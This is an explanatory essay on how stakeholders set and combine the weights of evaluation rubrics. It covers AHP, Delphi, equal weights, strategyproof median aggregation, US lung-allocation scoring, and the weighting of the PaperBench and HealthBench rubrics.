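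In the analytic hierarchy process, people usually judge how much more important one criterion is than another without considering the range of performance on each. The scale also stops at 9, so someone who rates accuracy 5 against safety and safety 5 against speed can't rate accuracy 25 against speed, as consistency would require. The number of comparisons grows quickly, from 15 for six criteria to 11,175 for the 150 in an average investment-banking rubric. Valerie Belton and Tony Gear showed in 1983 that when people also use the method to compare the options themselves, adding a copy of one option can reverse the order of the others. An evaluator who scores models on fixed ranges avoids this reversal.

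Having each member divide 100 points among the criteria is quicker. Everyone understands the task, and giving more to one criterion means taking from another. But the OECD's handbook on composite indicators recommends this method for no more than about a dozen indicators, and people tend to give a criterion more points in total when they see it split into two parts. As in swing weighting, members also need to know the range of scores on each criterion.

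The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, repeats any of these exercises over several rounds. Members give their answers and reasons anonymously, which keeps a senior member from dominating. A coordinator circulates a summary, members revise their answers, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of individual answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. However, those studies used questions with right answers, and there is rarely a right answer for weights. Members may also converge because they are tired of disagreeing, which is another reason to record dissent.

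Stakeholders can avoid the exercise altogether by using equal weights, which sometimes predict better than weights fitted to data. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared the two methods. In predicting how professors would later rate graduate students, equal weights produced predictions that had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for fitted weights applied to new students and 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgments. Fitted weights did better at distinguishing neurosis from psychosis, with a correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.34 for equal weights.

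Fitted weights can fail because they pick up chance patterns in small samples. Dawes could check each weighting method against an outcome, but a panel choosing weights usually can't. Equal weights are also riskier when the criteria conflict, as they do for code-review tools.

### Members who exaggerate

With any of these methods except equal weights, the evaluator has to combine the members' answers. Suppose three members propose accuracy weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the evaluator takes the mean, 0.5. If the member who wants 0.7 asks for 1.0 instead, the mean rises to 0.6, closer to what that member wants. The member who wants 0.3 can respond by asking for 0, which brings the mean back to 0.5, but then two of the three recorded proposals differ from what the members actually want.

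The median stays at 0.5 throughout. The member who wants 0.7 could move it only by proposing less than 0.5, which would take the median further from 0.7.

But with several criteria, the medians may not add up to 1. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem for cities that ask residents how to divide a budget. The table uses the numbers from one of the paper's examples, with criteria in place of public projects.

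| | Accuracy | Safety | Speed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Member 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Member 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Dividing each median by the sum of the medians makes the weights add up to 1, but it can reward exaggeration again. Suppose three members propose 0.3/0.7/0, 0.8/0.1/0.1 and 0/0.2/0.8. The medians are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and dividing by 0.6 gives 0.50/0.33/0.17. If the first member asks for 0.1/0.9/0 instead, the result becomes 0.25/0.50/0.25, and its total difference from the weights that member really wants falls from 0.73 to 0.50.

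Freeman and colleagues instead add invented proposals, called phantoms, to the real ones. They use one more phantom than there are members, and the same set for every criterion. In the version they call independent markets, the phantoms are evenly spaced upwards from 0, and the evaluator widens the spacing until the medians add up to 1. The next table applies this method to the proposals in the table above.

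| Phantoms | Median for accuracy | Median for safety | Median for speed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

In the middle row, the seven numbers for accuracy are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, so the median is 0.4. The final weights are 0.4/0.4/0.2.

Freeman and colleagues prove that no member can gain by misreporting under this rule, provided each member judges a result by adding up its differences from their preferred weights. The rule also gives minorities influence in proportion to their numbers. If six of ten members want all the weight on accuracy, three want it all on safety and one wants it all on speed, the rule sets the weights at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Minimising the members' total dissatisfaction would instead put all the weight on accuracy. However,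 a different set of weights will sometimes suit one member better and nobody worse, and Freeman and colleagues prove that every proportional rule of this type has the same flaw.

The result can also differ from the plain average. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) evaluates rules by the size of that difference. Here the average is 0.47/0.33/0.20, so the difference is small.

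The proof covers whether members honestly report the weights they want, but not why they want them. A developer may sincerely want whatever weights favour its own model. A developer that cares only about winning also won't judge a result by adding up differences, so it may still gain by misreporting. The evaluator therefore still needs to collect the proposals before anyone sees scores. It also needs to choose the members fairly, because a company that fills half the seats can control a median.

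### Weights for lung transplants

In the United States, weights help decide who is offered a donated lung. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules. From 2005 to 2023 it used a lung allocation score, for which *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* gives the formula

score = 100 × (P − 2W + 730) ÷ 1,095

W is the number of days a patient can expect to live during the next year without a transplant, and P is the number they can expect to live during the first year after one. Counting W twice gives urgency two thirds of the weight. The order of patients also depended on separate rules about distance, age and blood type, so the formula didn't show how much those factors counted.

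In 2020 OPTN's lung committee began to set weights for the factors in a single score. It used the analytic hierarchy process, first among its own members and then with anyone in the transplant community who wanted to take part. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reports that 196 people took part in the second round, taking eight minutes on average. Of these, 44 per cent worked at transplant hospitals and 31 per cent were patients, relatives or donors. The table shows the percentage weights for four of the factors.

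| Factor | Old policy (estimated) | Committee, 2020 | Community, 2020 | Adopted in 2023 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7 | 27 | 18 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after transplant | 3 | 10 | 19 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Patient's age | 4 | 26 | 22 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Distance and ease of delivery | 81 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

Researchers estimated the old policy's weights from how it had ranked patients. The 81 per cent weight for distance is a real example of a weight that depends on its range, because it compares a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Alcorn notes that with less extreme distances the weight was far lower, though still the highest.

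The main disagreement was over how to weigh urgency against survival. Of the weight given to those two, the committee assigned about 75 per cent to urgency. Every group in the community assigned it less, from 56 per cent among transplant hospital staff to 36 per cent among the general public. The score adopted in 2023 weights the two equally, but it uses survival for five years after a transplant, while the participants had considered survival for one year. Some had commented that they would vote differently for longer-term survival, so the participants' answers only weakly support the final weight.

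The sample was also uneven. According to minutes from OPTN (2020), many of the patients came from the Washington area because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part. Staff at organ recovery organisations gave ease of delivery more weight than other groups did, which may reflect their work.

The committee planned to discuss the reasons behind opposing views, sometimes by asking members to defend a position they didn't hold, and then repeat the exercise. Members also had software that showed how any set of weights would rank patients. Seeing these rankings is sensible when setting medical policy, but a panel that used the scores of competing AI models this way would see which models its weights favored. It could use scores from older or invented models instead.

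The disagreement continued after public consultation. Minutes from OPTN (2021) record general support for the proposal, but also concerns about logistics, survival after transplant and the weight for children. In November 2025, OPTN's board used an emergency procedure to raise the weight for ease of delivery from 10 to 15 per cent. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) explains that organisations were increasingly offering lungs outside the official order, and the board hoped shorter distances would make the order easier to follow.

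The board cut all the other weights in proportion, but it also replaced the scale that converts distance into points. Under the published formulas, a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor used to get about 1.3 points fewer than one 400 miles away, and now gets 9 fewer. The weight on distance rose by half, but the penalty for those extra 600 miles rose about sevenfold, so most of the change came from the new scale and can't be seen in the weights alone.

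Patients and doctors objected in public comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. Several reported that the lung committee had unanimously opposed the change, and one cited early modelling that suggested more high-risk patients would die while waiting. Another said that offers outside the official order had already fallen without the change. The new weights took effect in May 2026 and expire after twelve months unless the board adopts them permanently. Although the community had spent years agreeing on weights, the board could still change them without consulting the community first.

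### PaperBench and its co-authors

AI evaluators usually consult far fewer people about each rubric. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. Two research engineers drafted each rubric, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the original paper's authors checked it over several rounds. Each rubric took several weeks, and the OpenAI team approached 42 authors to find 20 who would take part.

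The rubrics contain 8,316 criteria, too many to compare in pairs. Starace and colleagues arranged each rubric as a tree, in which each weight is an item's importance relative to the others on the same branch. The people setting weights therefore only have to compare a few related items at a time. If a branch has half the rubric's weight, and a criterion has a quarter of that branch's weight, the criterion counts for an eighth of the total. The weights represent importance, not difficulty. The agents couldn't see the rubric while they worked.

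An author knows which results matter in a paper and has no obvious stake in which AI model reproduces them best, so this arrangement provides some of the benefit of a veil. But an author may still overrate a favourite contribution, and consulting only one doesn't show how much other experts would disagree. Starace and colleagues don't describe any disputes over particular weights, but they accept that many other versions of the rubrics would be "no less valid" and that they can't rule out loopholes.

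Physicians set the points in HealthBench. Lau and colleagues developed their benchmark with 502 current and former investment bankers, and several bankers agreed on each rubric. Bankers also reviewed every criterion marked "critical", the highest weight, to confirm that work failing it would be unacceptable to share with a client. Stakeholders can debate that question more easily than whether a criterion deserves a 5 or a 10, though it settles only which criteria get the highest weight.

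Even after stakeholders agree on weights, other choices can determine which model scores highest. In PaperBench's main test, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0 per cent and OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2 per cent. When the team changed the instructions and stopped the agents from finishing early, o1 scored 24.4 per cent and Claude 16.1 per cent under the same rubrics. A panel that wants its weights to determine the ranking also has to agree on how the evaluator will run the models.
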